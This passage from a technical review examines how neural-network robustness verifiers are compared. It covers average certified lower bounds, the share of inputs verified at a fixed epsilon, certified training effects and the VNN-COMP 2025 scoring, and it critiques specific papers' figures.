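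On a four-layer MNIST network, the average ℓ∞ bound was 0.0491 for CNN-Cert, 0.0456 for Dual-LP and 0.0406 for Fast-Lin. Dual-LP took 853 seconds per image, compared with 2.3 for CNN-Cert and 9 for Fast-Lin. Across all the purely convolutional ReLU networks and three norms, CNN-Cert's bounds were 14% to 25% larger than Fast-Lin's.

Most of these averages cover only ten images, because the slow methods took too long to run on more. When Boopathy and colleagues repeated some of the tests with 100 images, the gain over Fast-Lin's lines on the four-layer network fell only from 21% to 20%. A fragile image tends to lower every tool's bound, so the ratio between two tools' averages varies less from sample to sample than either average does.

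One of their networks, with two layers of 20 neurons each, was small enough for the exact tool Reluplex, which found an average minimum distortion of 0.0830. CNN-Cert certified 0.0371, 2% more than Fast-Lin's 0.0365, but both bounds were less than half the exact value. CNN-Cert closed only 0.0006 of the 0.0465 gap between Fast-Lin's bound and the exact value. Without the exact value, a reader would know only about the 2% improvement. The order of the tools can also depend on the norm. On this network, CNN-Cert and Dual-LP were level in ℓ∞, but in ℓ2 CNN-Cert's bound was 15% lower than Dual-LP's.

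Boopathy and colleagues also put the bounds to a riskier use, comparing architectures. They tested a network modelled on LeNet, an early convolutional design, with and without its pooling layers, which keep only the largest value in each small patch. The average bound was 0.0120 with pooling and 0.0273 without. They thought that such findings might help show which architectures are robust, and that CNN-Cert could help to search for better ones. But the attack distances give the opposite ranking, at 0.1705 with pooling and 0.1240 without. The network with pooling may well be more robust but harder to verify, since pooling adds a nonlinear operation that the tool has to relax.

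### VeriNet against DeepCert

Between 2019 and 2021, three groups proposed rules for bounding S-shaped activation functions with straight lines. RobustVerifier starts from a Taylor expansion at the midpoint of a neuron's range, VeriNet minimises the area between the line and the curve, and DeepCert chooses among several cases by comparing the slopes at the two ends of the range. Zhang and colleagues compared all three on 20 public sigmoid networks trained on MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small grey pictures of clothing) or CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs of ten kinds of object), using 100 random images for each network.

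RobustVerifier had the lowest average on all 20 networks. VeriNet beat DeepCert on 13 and lost on seven, from which Zhang and colleagues concluded that no existing rule is best everywhere. That seems right, but the count exaggerates how much the two tools differ. Their averages differ by 0.0001, one unit in the last printed digit, on 14 of the 20 networks, and never by more than 0.0004. A fair coin tossed 20 times gives a split at least as uneven as 13 to 7 about a quarter of the time.

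A later table in the same paper provides a check on this result, since it gives averages for the same tools on the same 20 networks. The description of the images is different (the first 100 in the test set, minus those misclassified), but every average is within 0.0001 of the earlier one. Two separate samples of this size would almost never agree so closely, so the images were probably the same. The order of the tools still changed. By the percentages in the later table, which are based on more digits than the printed averages, VeriNet leads on ten networks and DeepCert on eight, with two ties. The lead switched from one tool to the other on two CIFAR-10 networks.

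Zhang and colleagues average the bounds to reduce the effect of floating-point errors, which is reasonable because independent rounding errors partly cancel in a mean. They add that even a small difference between averages therefore reflects a big difference on individual inputs, but this doesn't follow. A gap of 0.0001 between averages over 100 images is a total difference of 0.01, which could come from one image or from a tiny difference on all of them.

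To find out which, one would subtract one tool's bound from the other's on each image and measure the spread of the differences. Even a count of the images on which each tool gives the higher bound would help. The tables instead give a separate mean and standard deviation for each tool. On a three-layer convolutional MNIST network, for example, the standard deviation is about 0.02, 200 times the gap between VeriNet and DeepCert. But most of that spread comes from some images being more robust than others, which affects both tools alike, so it doesn't show whether the gap is real.

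### NeWise on three kinds of network

NeWise, Zhang and colleagues' tool, is provably the tightest of its kind on networks without negative weights. They trained 22 such sigmoid networks for their main comparison, and NeWise had the largest average certified lower bound on every one. The appendix extends the comparison to 89 networks that use sigmoid, tanh or arctan, and NeWise again had the largest average bound on all of them.

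The experiments give some reassurance about the code, but a correct proof doesn't need the "strong independent validation" that Zhang and colleagues say these results provide. The experiments also measure the size of the advantage, which the theorem doesn't specify. On the 22 networks, the gains range from 2.49% to 96.22%. The largest gain is over RobustVerifier, from 0.0159 to 0.0312, on a Fashion-MNIST network with four layers of 100 neurons. VeriNet was the best of the older tools on that network, with 0.0194, and the gain over it is 61%.

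Networks without negative weights are also unusual, and the restriction seems to reduce accuracy. The CIFAR-10 networks classify only about 40% of test images correctly. The averages leave out misclassified images, so each CIFAR-10 average probably covers about 40 images rather than 100.

On ordinary networks, whose weights have both signs, the results depended on architecture. NeWise trailed DeepCert by 5% to 12% and VeriNet by 7% to 12% on all nine fully connected networks. It came first on all 11 convolutional networks, with a median gain over DeepCert of 4.9% and a gain of 35.6% on one eight-layer MNIST network. Zhang and colleagues suggest that weight sharing among the neurons in a layer may bring convolutional networks closer to the case their theorem covers.

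That can't be the whole explanation. Wu and colleagues, most of whom also worked on NeWise, later ran it on ten convolutional networks that share weights in the same way but use tanh or arctan, and it averaged a lower bound than VeriNet on all ten. On a six-layer MNIST network with tanh, for instance, NeWise averaged 0.0100 and VeriNet 0.0120. So NeWise leads on the ordinary convolutional networks with sigmoid in these tests, but its lead apparently doesn't extend much further.

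Zhang and colleagues wrote all four methods in Python themselves to make the comparison fair. This removes programming differences unrelated to the lines, and the running times came out about equal. But "VeriNet" in their tables means only VeriNet's rule for drawing lines. The paper that introduced VeriNet, by Henriksen and Lomuscio, was about adaptive refinement and adversarial search, so the full tool may do better than these averages suggest. A reimplementation can also contain mistakes that lower a competitor's score, and whoever writes it has little reason to look for them.

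### The headline percentages

The abstract of the NeWise paper reports an improvement of up to 251.28% in certified lower bounds, and the introduction adds a figure of 122.22% for convolutional networks. Both figures come from columns for the standard deviation of the bounds, so the 251% cited earlier as NeWise's best improvement in average bounds is an increase in their standard deviation. For some experiments, the main text gives only standard deviations to save space, and the averages are in the appendix.

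| Network and competitor | Gain in standard deviation | Gain in average |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST, tanh, three layers of 700 neurons, over DeepCert | 251.28% | 170.99% |
| MNIST, sigmoid, eight-layer convolutional, over RobustVerifier | 122.22% | 73.75% |
| MNIST, sigmoid, convolutional with one hidden layer, over RobustVerifier | 160.66% | 64.90% |

The third row is for the gradient-descent method that Zhang and colleagues use for networks with one hidden layer. The appendix gives 122.57% instead of 160.66% for the same network and competitor. The competitor's standard deviation is the same in both places, so the new method's must have changed, perhaps because the method starts from random points.

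Zhang and colleagues include the standard deviation because they regard it as a measure of sensitivity, an idea they took from the DeepCert paper. In their view, a larger deviation means that the tool responds better to differences between images. They found that the average and the deviation rise and fall together, and they read this as a sign that tighter approximations are more sensitive.

A simpler explanation is that the bounds themselves grew. If a tool doubled every bound, the average and the standard deviation would both double, but the tool would distinguish between images no better than before. In the first row of the table, the standard deviation grew by a factor of 3.51 and the average by a factor of 2.71, so scaling accounts for most of the 251% increase. Relative to the average, the standard deviation rose by only 30%, probably because NeWise gained proportionally more on images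 whose bounds were already large, which isn't clearly an advantage.

A larger deviation can also indicate a worse tool. Suppose two images both have a true distance of 0.05. A tool that certifies 0.04 for each has a standard deviation of zero. A tool that certifies 0.04 for one and 0.02 for the other is worse, and its standard deviation is 0.01. A test of sensitivity would check whether a tool's bounds follow the true distances from image to image, or at least the attack distances, but the standard deviation is calculated without either.

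The gains in the average are still large. The largest for tanh is 207.77%, over RobustVerifier on an MNIST network with five layers of 100 neurons, but there the average bound rises only from 0.0010 to 0.0032. Both averages are smaller than one brightness step in an ordinary image file, which has 256 steps, each about 0.0039 on a scale of width 1. On a six-layer convolutional network with sigmoids, NeWise's average was 0.0968, compared with 0.0788 for DeepCert. That gain is only 23%, but the absolute increase is about eight times as large as in the tanh example. Someone who needs protection at a particular ε would care about the absolute increase.

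### DualApp

Wu and colleagues built DualApp to address a different source of slack. A verifier has to fit its lines to the range it has computed for each neuron, which is usually wider than the true range. Take a sigmoid neuron whose true inputs run from −1 to 1 but whose computed range is −2 to 2. The tangent to the curve at 2 has a height of 0.776 at z = 1, where the sigmoid is 0.731. The tangent at 1 is exact at that point and stays above the curve from −2 to 2, so it is a valid upper line, and it is tighter over the true range. But the tool has only the computed range, which doesn't show that the true inputs end at 1.

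DualApp estimates the true range of each neuron's input by feeding 1,000 random images from the ball through the network and recording the smallest and largest values. This sampled range lies within the true one. DualApp then tries the tangents at the ends of the sampled range, and uses one only if it is valid on the whole computed range. Otherwise, it uses a different tangent. The proof therefore stays valid even if a poor sample makes the bound smaller. A second version replaces random sampling with a gradient step for each neuron. It took longer but gave larger bounds on all 16 networks where Wu and colleagues compared the two.

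Wu and colleagues assembled 84 networks and compared the sampling version with four other tools. The table shows average bounds for six of their sigmoid networks.

| Network | RobustVerifier | DeepCert | VeriNet | NeWise | DualApp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, fully connected, 5×100 | 0.0052 | 0.0061 | 0.0062 | 0.0058 | 0.0063 |
| MNIST, convolutional, 4 layers | 0.0522 | 0.0539 | 0.0543 | 0.0570 | 0.0582 |
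| MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.0685 | 0.0878 | 0.0882 | 0.0956 | 0.1141 |
| Fashion-MNIST, convolutional, 8 layers | 0.0825 | 0.1245 | 0.1238 | 0.1455 | 0.1412 |
| CIFAR-10, convolutional, 6 layers | 0.0212 | 0.0224 | 0.0223 | 0.0229 | 0.0234 |
| CIFAR-10, fully connected, 3×700 | 0.0040 | 0.0043 | 0.0043 | 0.0035 | 0.0043 |

In the full table, DualApp wins 67 of 68 comparisons with four competitors on 17 sigmoid networks, a more consistent record than NeWise's on ordinary networks. Its largest and best-known gain, 71.22%, is over RobustVerifier on the eight-layer Fashion-MNIST network. Its only loss is on the same network, where it is 2.97% behind NeWise. Its median gain over the best competitor on each network is about 2.1%.

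DualApp's largest gain over the best competitor, by far, is 19.4% on the eight-layer MNIST network, but there is reason to doubt it. Wu and colleagues give NeWise an average of 0.0956 on this network, while the NeWise paper gives 0.1191. The two papers' averages for DeepCert, VeriNet and RobustVerifier agree to the last shared digit. Either one of the NeWise figures is wrong or the tool changed between the papers. If 0.1191 is right, DualApp's average of 0.1141 is about 4% lower than NeWise's.

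Wu and colleagues describe their images as 100 random inputs from each dataset, but two random samples would not agree so closely on the other averages. The two papers therefore probably share their images as well as many of their networks. The research group also overlaps, and two of its members had built DeepCert. This makes the second paper a useful extension of the first, but not an independent replication.

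DualApp also takes longer. On the eight-layer Fashion-MNIST network it took 37 seconds per image, against about 13 for the other tools. On the four-layer MNIST network it took 14.7 seconds instead of about one, for a bound 2% larger than NeWise's. Wu and colleagues consider the extra time negligible compared with the improvement. Whether it is depends on what other methods could achieve in the same time, since they can also get larger bounds by running longer, for example by adjusting the lines through gradient descent. The experiment reports each tool's time but doesn't give every tool the same amount.

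### Later papers and other lower bounds

Researchers still compete to produce tighter certified bounds. The 2025 paper *Tightening Robustness Verification of MaxPool-based Neural Networks via Minimizing the Over-Approximation Zone* presents a tool for networks with pooling layers and treats better verified results as the key criterion for judging incomplete verifiers.

Papers about sigmoid networks sometimes use "lower bound" for a different quantity. *Achieving the Tightest Relaxation of Sigmoids for Formal Verification* (2024) adjusts the bounding lines to maximise a lower bound on the network's output within a fixed ball. *Automated Design of Linear Bounding Functions for Sigmoidal Nonlinearities in Neural Networks* (König, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) uses an automated search for better lines and improves the "average global lower bound" by 25% on average, which is probably the same kind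 of bound. Such a bound is a score, not a distance. If the lower bound on a margin rises from −4 to −3, it has improved by 25%, but the tool still can't verify the image. Percentage improvements in such a bound therefore aren't comparable with those reported for NeWise and DualApp.

In a later version of the DualApp work, published in 2023, Xue and colleagues reported that the certified lower bound improved by 10.64% on average and by 66.53% at most. The maximum equals the gain over RobustVerifier on the eight-layer MNIST network in the first version. They also reported improvements of 100% to 1,000% in the verified robustness ratio.

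These figures are compatible, because a small change in the bounds can move many images across a fixed threshold. Suppose a tool's bounds on ten images are 0.041, 0.042 and so on up to 0.050. At ε = 0.05 it verifies one image. A second tool with bounds 10% larger on every image verifies five, so its ratio is 400% higher. At ε = 0.04 both tools verify all ten, so their ratios are equal.

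## Tool comparisons by the share of inputs verified at a fixed epsilon

A comparison at a fixed ε needs no binary search. Researchers choose a network, a sample of images, an ε and a time limit, run each tool once on every image, and count the "verified" answers. Most also attack the same images. An image that a sound tool verifies is certainly robust, and an image on which the attack succeeds is certainly not, so

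share verified ≤ share truly robust ≤ share that survives the attack

provided that all three have the same denominator.

Suppose a network classifies 90 images correctly, an attack finds counterexamples for 20 of them, and a tool verifies 63. Then between 63 and 70 of the images are robust, and seven remain undecided. Some of the seven may be robust but hard to verify, and others may have counterexamples that the attack missed. Another sound verifier could therefore verify at most seven more images than this tool. If the attack had succeeded on only two images, that limit would be 25.

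### From exact counts to branch and bound

In 2017, Tjeng and colleagues used a mixed-integer verifier to determine, for every image, whether an MNIST classifier was robust at ε = 0.1. Exact methods ran out of time on larger networks, and the share of inputs verified became a way to measure how much a faster tool could still prove. DeepPoly's developers reported this share for a range of ε in 2019. β-CROWN, from 2021, combines fast linear bounds with branch and bound. It is now part of the public verifier α,β-CROWN, which several newer tools extend.

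Branch and bound splits a problem into cases and bounds each case separately. *Clip-and-Verify* (2025) gives an example with two inputs, x₁ between −1 and 2 and x₂ between −2 and 1. The network's output is

ReLU(x₁ − 7x₂ + 6) − ReLU(5x₁ − x₂ − 7)

and the task is to prove that it never falls below zero. Linear bounds over the whole region give a minimum of about −3.17, which proves nothing. The tool then splits on the first neuron. In the case where that neuron is off, x₁ − 7x₂ + 6 is at most 0. This forces x₁ to be at most 1 and x₂ to be at least 5/7, and the input to the second neuron can then never exceed −3. Both neurons are off, the output is exactly 0, and the tool has proved this case.

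The other case contains a counterexample. At x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 1, the two neurons receive 1 and 2, and the output is −1. A full run would therefore return "violated".

The number of cases can double with every unstable neuron, so the time limit largely determines how many images a tool finishes. The extensions of β-CROWN try to tighten the bounds in each case. GCP-CROWN uses a mixed-integer solver to find cutting planes, which are extra linear constraints that tighten the relaxation. BICCOS derives such constraints from conflicts it finds during branching. *Clip-and-Verify* reuses the inequality from each split to shrink the input region and the neurons' ranges. It does this with simple formulas instead of a linear-programming solver, which would take hundreds of times longer.

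### Current results on shared networks

The table shows verified accuracy on six CIFAR-10 networks at an ℓ∞ radius of 2/255, with a limit of 200 seconds per image. The last column gives an upper bound on the share of images that are robust. All the percentages are multiples of 0.5, so each sample probably had 200 images.

| Network | β-CROWN | GCP-CROWN | BICCOS | BICCOS with clipping | Upper limit |
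|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN-A-Adv | 45.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 50.0% |
| CNN-A-Adv-4 | 46.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 48.5% | 49.5% |
| CNN-A-Mix | 42.0% | 47.5% | 48.0% | 48.0% | 53.0% |
| CNN-A-Mix-4 | 51.0% | 55.0% | 56.0% | 56.5% | 57.5% |
| CNN-B-Adv | 47.0% | 49.5% | 51.0% | 51.5% | 65.0% |
| CNN-B-Adv-4 | 55.0% | 58.5% | 59.5% | 60.5% | 63.5% |

BICCOS verifies a share of inputs two to six percentage points higher than β-CROWN does. Clipping then adds no images on three of the networks and one or two on each of the others, for a total of four out of 1,200. Only three images remain undecided on CNN-A-Adv, so later tools can hardly improve on BICCOS there. CNN-B-Adv still has 27 undecided images, which makes it much more useful for comparing new tools.

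The verified share also does not reflect gains in speed. Adding clipping to β-CROWN on CNN-A-Adv leaves the verified share at 45.5% but cuts the average time per verified image from 5.26 to 1.35 seconds. For someone with many images to check, that speedup would matter more than one additional proof.

These tools score much lower in a test with the ℓ2 norm. *SDP-CROWN* (2025) reports verified accuracy on the first 200 test images, with a 300-second limit for the branch-and-bound tools. On a CIFAR-10 CNN-B network at an ℓ2 radius of 24/255, β-CROWN, GCP-CROWN and BICCOS each verified 3% of the images. SDP-CROWN, the tool the paper introduces, verified 49.5% and took 16 seconds per image. The network classified 59.5% of the images correctly under attack.

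The older tools do badly here because their linear bounds have to hold over a box. An ℓ2 ball of radius ε fits inside a box that extends ε along each axis, but the box's corners are √n times as far from the centre as the ball's surface, where n is the number of dimensions. For a CIFAR-10 image, which has 3,072 numbers, the corners are about 55 times as far away. SDP-CROWN keeps the slopes of these bounds but uses a semidefinite relaxation over the ball itself to compute how far to shift them. For a single layer of ReLUs with the ball centred on zero, this can make the shift up to √n times smaller.

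SDP-CROWN's advantage doesn't hold on every network. On a small fully connected MNIST network at an ℓ2 radius of 1.0, it verified 32.5% of inputs, compared with 41% for GCP-CROWN. BM-Full, a much slower semidefinite tool, verified 53%, one percentage point below the share that survived the attack. It took about 18 minutes per image and was too slow for any of the other networks.

### Two verifiers in sequence

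One proof is enough to show that an image is robust, so researchers can pool the results of several sound tools. Maleki, Adibi and colleagues' procedure runs a fast verifier based on linear programming on every image, then runs a slower one based on semidefinite programming on the images that the first couldn't verify. In the earlier example, this raised the verified share from 22% for the semidefinite verifier alone to 36%. That example uses a two-layer MNIST classifier with 500 hidden neurons and an ε of 0.25 in the ℓ∞ norm.

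The verifier that needs less computation surprisingly helps, even though the semidefinite relaxation is supposed to be the tighter of the two. Maleki and colleagues explain that the semidefinite solver often fails to converge on some inputs because the computation is so demanding. The semidefinite verifier took an average of 156 minutes per image. A relaxation's tightness describes the bound at its optimum, and a solver that never gets near the optimum may return nothing usable.

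At ε = 0.25, the linear verifier certified 14% of the images, the semidefinite one certified 22%, and the sequence certified 36%. Since 36% is the sum of the other two, the semidefinite verifier failed on every image that the linear one certified. (The percentages in these experiments are all even, which suggests 50 test images, so the two verifiers would have certified seven and 11.) At ε = 0.2, the linear verifier also certified 14%, the semidefinite one certified 66%, and the sequence certified 68%, so the linear verifier added only one image. Convergence failures may explain the change between 0.2 and 0.25, but a count of the failed runs would make this explanation more convincing.

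The plain sequence reduced the time from 156 minutes to 134. The reported reduction to 72 minutes came from a variant that also drops constraints with little effect on the bound. Another variant, which adds the constraints in stages, took 177 minutes, longer than the semidefinite verifier alone.

The upper limit is also uncertain. Maleki and colleagues give it as 48% in their introduction, but they report in their appendix that the attack succeeded on 58% of the images, which would make it 42%. The sequence leaves 12% of the images undecided if the limit is 48%, and 6% if it is 42%.

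### Choosing an ε that separates tools

Every reasonable tool verifies nearly every image when ε is very small, and hardly any images are robust when ε is very large. On MNIST, as Li and colleagues point out, a change of 0.5 per pixel can turn any image into the same uniform grey. The network gives that grey image one label, so every image with a different label fails at ε = 0.5. Tools can differ only at intermediate values of ε, and their ranking may depend on which value is used.

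*FOCUSBRANCH* (Deng, He and colleagues, 2026) includes a comparison in which a tie between tools quickly turns into a large gap. The paper studies robustness in the ℓ0 norm, which counts changed pixels. This robustness is hard to verify because there are so many ways to choose the pixels. An MNIST image has about 2.4 trillion sets of five pixels.

FocusBranch handles many of these sets at once. It defines a group by a list of focus pixels and a minimum number of changed pixels that must come from that list. For a linear bound, the worst change in a group is easy to find by taking the required number of most damaging pixels from the list, then the most damaging of all the remaining pixels. If the resulting bound is too loose, the tool splits the group into smaller ones, and it sends the last unresolved cases to a mixed-integer solver. The strongest earlier tool, CoVerD+top-t-GP, uses only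 groups in which all the changed pixels come from the list.

FocusBranch verified 99.8% of the images tested at ε = 3, 98.8% at ε = 4 and 86.6% at ε = 5. The 99.8% figure includes two difficult networks that Deng and colleagues tested only at ε = 3. The table shows the combined results for the other 11 networks.

| Changed pixels (ε) | Images tested | FocusBranch | CoVerD+top-t-GP |
|---|---|---|---|
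| 3 | 940 | 100% | 100% |
| 4 | 849 | 98.8% | 92.1% |
| 5 | 740 | 86.6% | 50.7% |
| 6 | 646 | 56.8% | 20.3% |

FocusBranch and the older tool verify the same number of images at ε = 3 pixels, but at ε = 5 FocusBranch verifies 641 and the older tool 375. A comparison at ε = 3 alone would have missed this improvement, and one at ε = 5 alone would have made the older tool look weak, even though it is adequate for smaller changes.

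### Removing images that an attack has already broken

The number of images in the table falls because Deng and colleagues first ran an attack and removed every image with a known counterexample at the chosen ε. This makes their percentages higher than verified robustness ratios. At ε = 5, the 641 verified images are 86.6% of the remaining images but only about 61% of the images that the networks classify correctly.

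Excluding images that an attack breaks is a sensible choice for comparing verifiers. The percentage then shows how much of the possible total a tool has verified, and it equals 100% exactly when no image remains undecided. But it also depends on the attack, because a stronger attack excludes more images that no sound tool could verify. This raises the percentage even when the tool verifies no additional images.

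The share of candidates verified is also unsuitable for comparing networks, because a network with a slightly higher share can have far fewer images proved robust. At ε = 5, FocusBranch verified 52 of 57 candidates (91%) on the network afc1 and 70 of 79 (89%) on afc2. Both networks classify all 100 of their test images correctly, so their verified robustness ratios are 52% and 70%.

The denominator can even change within one table. *Clip-and-Verify* reports 60 verified cases on a CIFAR-10 residual network as 83.33%, so the denominator is 72, the number of cases that could still be robust. For a set of CIFAR-100 networks, it reports 119 verified cases as 59.5%, so the denominator is 200, although at most 168 of those cases could be robust. Dividing by 168 would give 71%. The change doesn't affect comparisons of tools within a row, but a reader who compares the rows will think the CIFAR-100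 cases are harder than they are.

### Time limits and hardware

For their survey, Li and colleagues tested about 20 verification methods on 100 CIFAR-10 images at an ℓ∞ perturbation radius of 8/255. They allowed 60 seconds per image and counted a timeout as a failure. With 14 networks, this limit kept the total running time for each method to about a day.

With a time limit this short, a complete verifier can do worse than an incomplete one. On a fully connected network trained on adversarial examples, the mixed-integer method verified 1% of images and CROWN verified 6%, while 23% of images survived the attack. The mixed-integer method is complete, so its 1% score reflects only its speed.

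A score of zero is particularly hard to interpret, because the method may have been either too loose or too slow. CROWN and DeepPoly compute nearly the same bounds, and their scores agree on 13 of the 14 networks. On the other, a large convolutional network, DeepPoly verified 7% of inputs and CROWN verified none, probably because CROWN was too slow.

Faster hardware can also raise the share of inputs verified, because it finishes more cases before the time limit. Deng and colleagues ran their tests on a server with four H100 GPUs. FocusBranch can process many groups in parallel on a GPU, while CoVerD+top-t-GP cannot. On convolutional networks, FocusBranch seldom uses the new kinds of group, so its lead there (274 images against 196 at ε = 5) probably comes mostly from parallel processing. This helps users who have such hardware, but it isn't evidence for the new way of grouping pixels. Deng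 and colleagues also set a limit of 30 minutes for most networks, whereas an earlier study of CoVerD allowed five hours. CoVerD+top-t-GP might close some of the gap with more time.

Average running times can be misleading if they cover only the verified images, as they do in both *FOCUSBRANCH* and *Clip-and-Verify*. On a network called afc4, the average for CoVerD+top-t-GP fell from about 109 seconds at ε = 4 to 91 at ε = 5 and 33 at ε = 6, even though the task was getting harder. The average fell because the tool verified fewer images (92%, 51% and 31% of the candidates), and the ones it still verified were the easy ones. A tool that fails to verify every difficult image can therefore look fast. Counting each failure at the full time limit would avoid this, as would plotting the number of verified images against the time allowed.

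### Networks trained to suit a verifier

Training affects the verified share more than most of the settings above. In certified training, developers compute a verifier's bound during training and adjust the weights to improve it. This can make the network more robust, but it also makes the network easier to verify with that verifier and closely related ones.

Li and colleagues trained each of their seven architectures twice, once on adversarial examples and once with CROWN-IBP, a certified training method built on interval arithmetic and CROWN. The table shows three of the architectures, from a fully connected network with about 50 neurons to a fairly large convolutional one.

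| Network | Training | Intervals | CROWN | Branch and bound | Mixed-integer | Survived attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FCNN-A | Adversarial | 0% | 15% | 19% | 19% | 22% |
| FCNN-A | Certified | 27% | 27% | 27% | 27% | 28% |
| CNN-A | Adversarial | 0% | 8% | 8% | 0% | 34% |
| CNN-A | Certified | 34% | 33% | 34% | 34% | 34% |
| CNN-C | Adversarial | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 36% |
| CNN-C | Certified | 38% | 0% | 14% | 0% | 40% |

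Interval arithmetic is the loosest of these methods and verified nothing on any adversarially trained network, but it came first by a wide margin on the certified copy of CNN-C. A developer could therefore make interval arithmetic look like the best or the worst verifier in the table by choosing the networks. The certified copy of CNN-A can't separate the methods, because three of them reach the upper limit and CROWN is one image short.

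The two CNN-A networks also show how the verified share can mislead about robustness. On both, 34% of images survived the attack. The best verifier proved robustness for all of that 34% on the certified copy but for only 8% of images on the adversarial one, so the truly robust shares could be equal or differ by as much as 26 points.

Maleki and colleagues narrow this kind of uncertainty for two MNIST networks of identical size. LP-NN's training used a linear relaxation, and Grad-NN's used a penalty based on semidefinite programming. At ε = 0.2, the linear verifier certified 78% of images on LP-NN and 14% on Grad-NN, a difference of 64 percentage points. But the sequence of two verifiers certified 68% on Grad-NN. Because the attack succeeded on some images, at most 84% can be robust on LP-NN and 72% on Grad-NN. The share of robust images therefore differs by between 6 and 16 points.

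Maleki and colleagues also report that the semidefinite verifier gives the two networks the same verified share, and they take this as a sign that an independent verifier removes the bias. This evidence is weak because the verifier's average running times for the two networks also match, to a hundredth of a minute, at all four values of ε. Two separate sets of runs would almost never agree that closely, so one network's results were probably reported for both.

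Training probably also explains some of SDP-CROWN's lead in the ℓ2 tests. *SDP-CROWN* uses networks retrained to have a small Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the outputs can change as the input changes. The retraining had a reasonable aim, to give the networks some ℓ2 robustness to verify, but it penalised the spectral norms of the weight matrices (the most that each matrix can stretch a vector). SDP-CROWN multiplies those same norms to find the size of the ball at each layer. A simple method that only multiplies the norms verified 33% of inputs on the CNN-B network, 11 times as many as β-CROWN, after a single 0.3-second calculation for the whole network. SDP-CROWN verified 49.5%, so its relaxation clearly contributes too, but its lead over β-CROWN could be much smaller on networks trained in other ways.

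Li and colleagues note that training against a tighter relaxation may not produce networks with higher verified accuracy, and that intervals do almost as well as any other relaxation. One conjecture is that tighter relaxations make the training objective less smooth and therefore harder for gradient descent to optimize. Verified accuracy at the end of training therefore isn't a reliable way to rank the relaxations themselves.

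### What a single query per image can answer

Despite these complications, the verified share is more practical to measure than the average certified lower bound because it needs only one query per image. With 100 images and a limit of 30 minutes per query, a tool needs at most 50 hours. A binary search with ten steps per image could take 500 hours, and many of its queries would fall close to the largest ε that the tool can certify, where proofs tend to be slowest.

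The share of inputs verified at a fixed ε can also give users a guarantee about a known level of noise. If a camera's sensor noise never changes a pixel by more than 2/255, at least the share of tested images verified at 2/255 will keep their label under any such noise. An average certified lower bound of 3/255 gives no such guarantee. An attack at the same ε gives an upper limit on the share that keep their label, so the user can see how many robust images the verifier might have failed to verify.

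A drawback of fixing ε is that a result at 2/255 gives little information about 3/255. Testing several values helps, and it takes less computation than it seems if the largest is tested first, because a proof at one ε also covers every smaller one. In Deng and colleagues' experiments, the 367 images that FocusBranch verified at ε = 6 are all among the 740 candidates at ε = 5, so about half of those candidates would need no further run.

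## Competitions and independent benchmark studies

The developers of a new verifier usually choose the networks, the ε, the time limit and the computer for their comparison with older tools. Since 2020, the annual International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP) has taken most of these choices away from any single team. *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, 2025) reports that the 2025 edition ranked seven tools. The organisers ran every tool on rented cloud machines of about equal cost, and each team picked a machine with or without a GPU. Teams also had to fix their settings before the organisers published the final test sets.

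### How answers become points

An instance consists of a network, a property and a time limit. A local robustness instance also fixes the image and ε. A benchmark is a set of related instances, such as 100 images for one classifier.

In 2025, a tool earned 10 points for each correct proof or valid counterexample. It earned nothing for "unknown", a crash or a timeout, and lost 150 points for a wrong answer, a penalty meant to deter unsound tools. Unlike earlier editions, this one had no bonus for speed. The organisers then scaled the points on each benchmark so that the best tool got 100, and added up the scaled scores.

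Suppose two tools compete on an easy benchmark with 200 instances and a hard one with 10:

| | Tool A | Tool B |
|---|---|---|
| Easy benchmark | 200 solved, score 100 | 190 solved, score 95 |
| Hard benchmark | 2 solved, score 50 | 4 solved, score 100 |
| Total | 202 solved, score 150 | 194 solved, score 195 |

Tool B wins although it solved fewer instances. If one of B's four answers on the hard benchmark were a false "verified" and A had a counterexample, B's points there would fall from 40 to 3 × 10 − 150 = −120, which counts as a score of zero. A's 20 points would then be the best result, so A would get 100 and win by 200 to 95.

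Nobody knows the right answer to most instances in advance, so a "verified" answer counts as wrong only if some tool produces a valid counterexample. A tool that guessed "verified" would gain points on average if fewer than 1 in 16 of its guesses were refuted.

### Why the score is not a verified robustness ratio

Counterexamples earn as many points as proofs, and this can decide the ranking. The cora benchmark has 180 instances about image classifiers. nnenum, NNV and CORA (whose developers proposed the benchmark) each proved 19 of them, so at a fixed ε their verified robustness ratios would be equal. But they found 4, 57 and 124 counterexamples respectively, and scored 15.0, 49.7 and 93.5.

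The 16 benchmarks behind the 2025 ranking cover many properties unrelated to small changes to an image, including collision warnings for aircraft, error bounds for database indexes, and logic puzzles rewritten as networks. Only three (cora, cifar100 and tinyimagenet) consist of ordinary robustness questions about images, though a few others are closely related.

Even on these benchmarks, the share of instances proved may be a poor measure of the network's robustness. For cifar100, the proposers removed every image that plain CROWN could verify, to make the test harder. The winning tool proved 100 of the remaining 200 instances. That 50% is useful for comparing tools, but the network's verified accuracy could be much higher or lower.

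Scaling also changes how many points each answer earns. The cersyve benchmark, on safety certificates for control systems, has 12 instances, while safenlp, on sentence classifiers, has 1,080. If the best tool solves everything, each instance earns 8.3 points in cersyve and 0.09 in safenlp. This stops a single large benchmark such as safenlp, which has 40% of all the instances, from deciding the competition, but it lets a few answers on a small benchmark have a large effect on the score.

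Like any test at a single ε, the competition doesn't measure a certified lower bound. One optional benchmark, on traffic signs, tests the same images at five values of ε. Only α,β-CROWN scored on it in 2025, with 43 counterexamples and no proofs in 45 instances, so the results give upper limits on robustness but no certified lower bounds.

### The 2025 results

Kaulen and colleagues published two rankings because, due to rounding, some counterexamples narrowly failed to violate the property when the organisers replayed them on their own machines. In the main ranking, a counterexample had to violate the property exactly to refute another tool's "verified" answer, while the alternative ranking allowed an error of one millionth. The table gives both scores, out of a possible 1,600, and the numbers of proofs and counterexamples from the main ranking.

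| Tool | Main score | Alternative score | Proofs | Counterexamples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 1,566.9 | 1,600.0 | 1,493 | 1,082 |
| NeuralSAT | 1,430.2 | 1,360.1 | 1,382 | 1,055 |
| PyRAT | 1,228.4 | 1,218.5 | 1,074 | 1,018 |
| CORA | 987.2 | 954.6 | 926 | 946 |
| NNV | 796.4 | 697.3 | 747 | 354 |
| nnenum | 740.3 | 740.8 | 810 | 786 |
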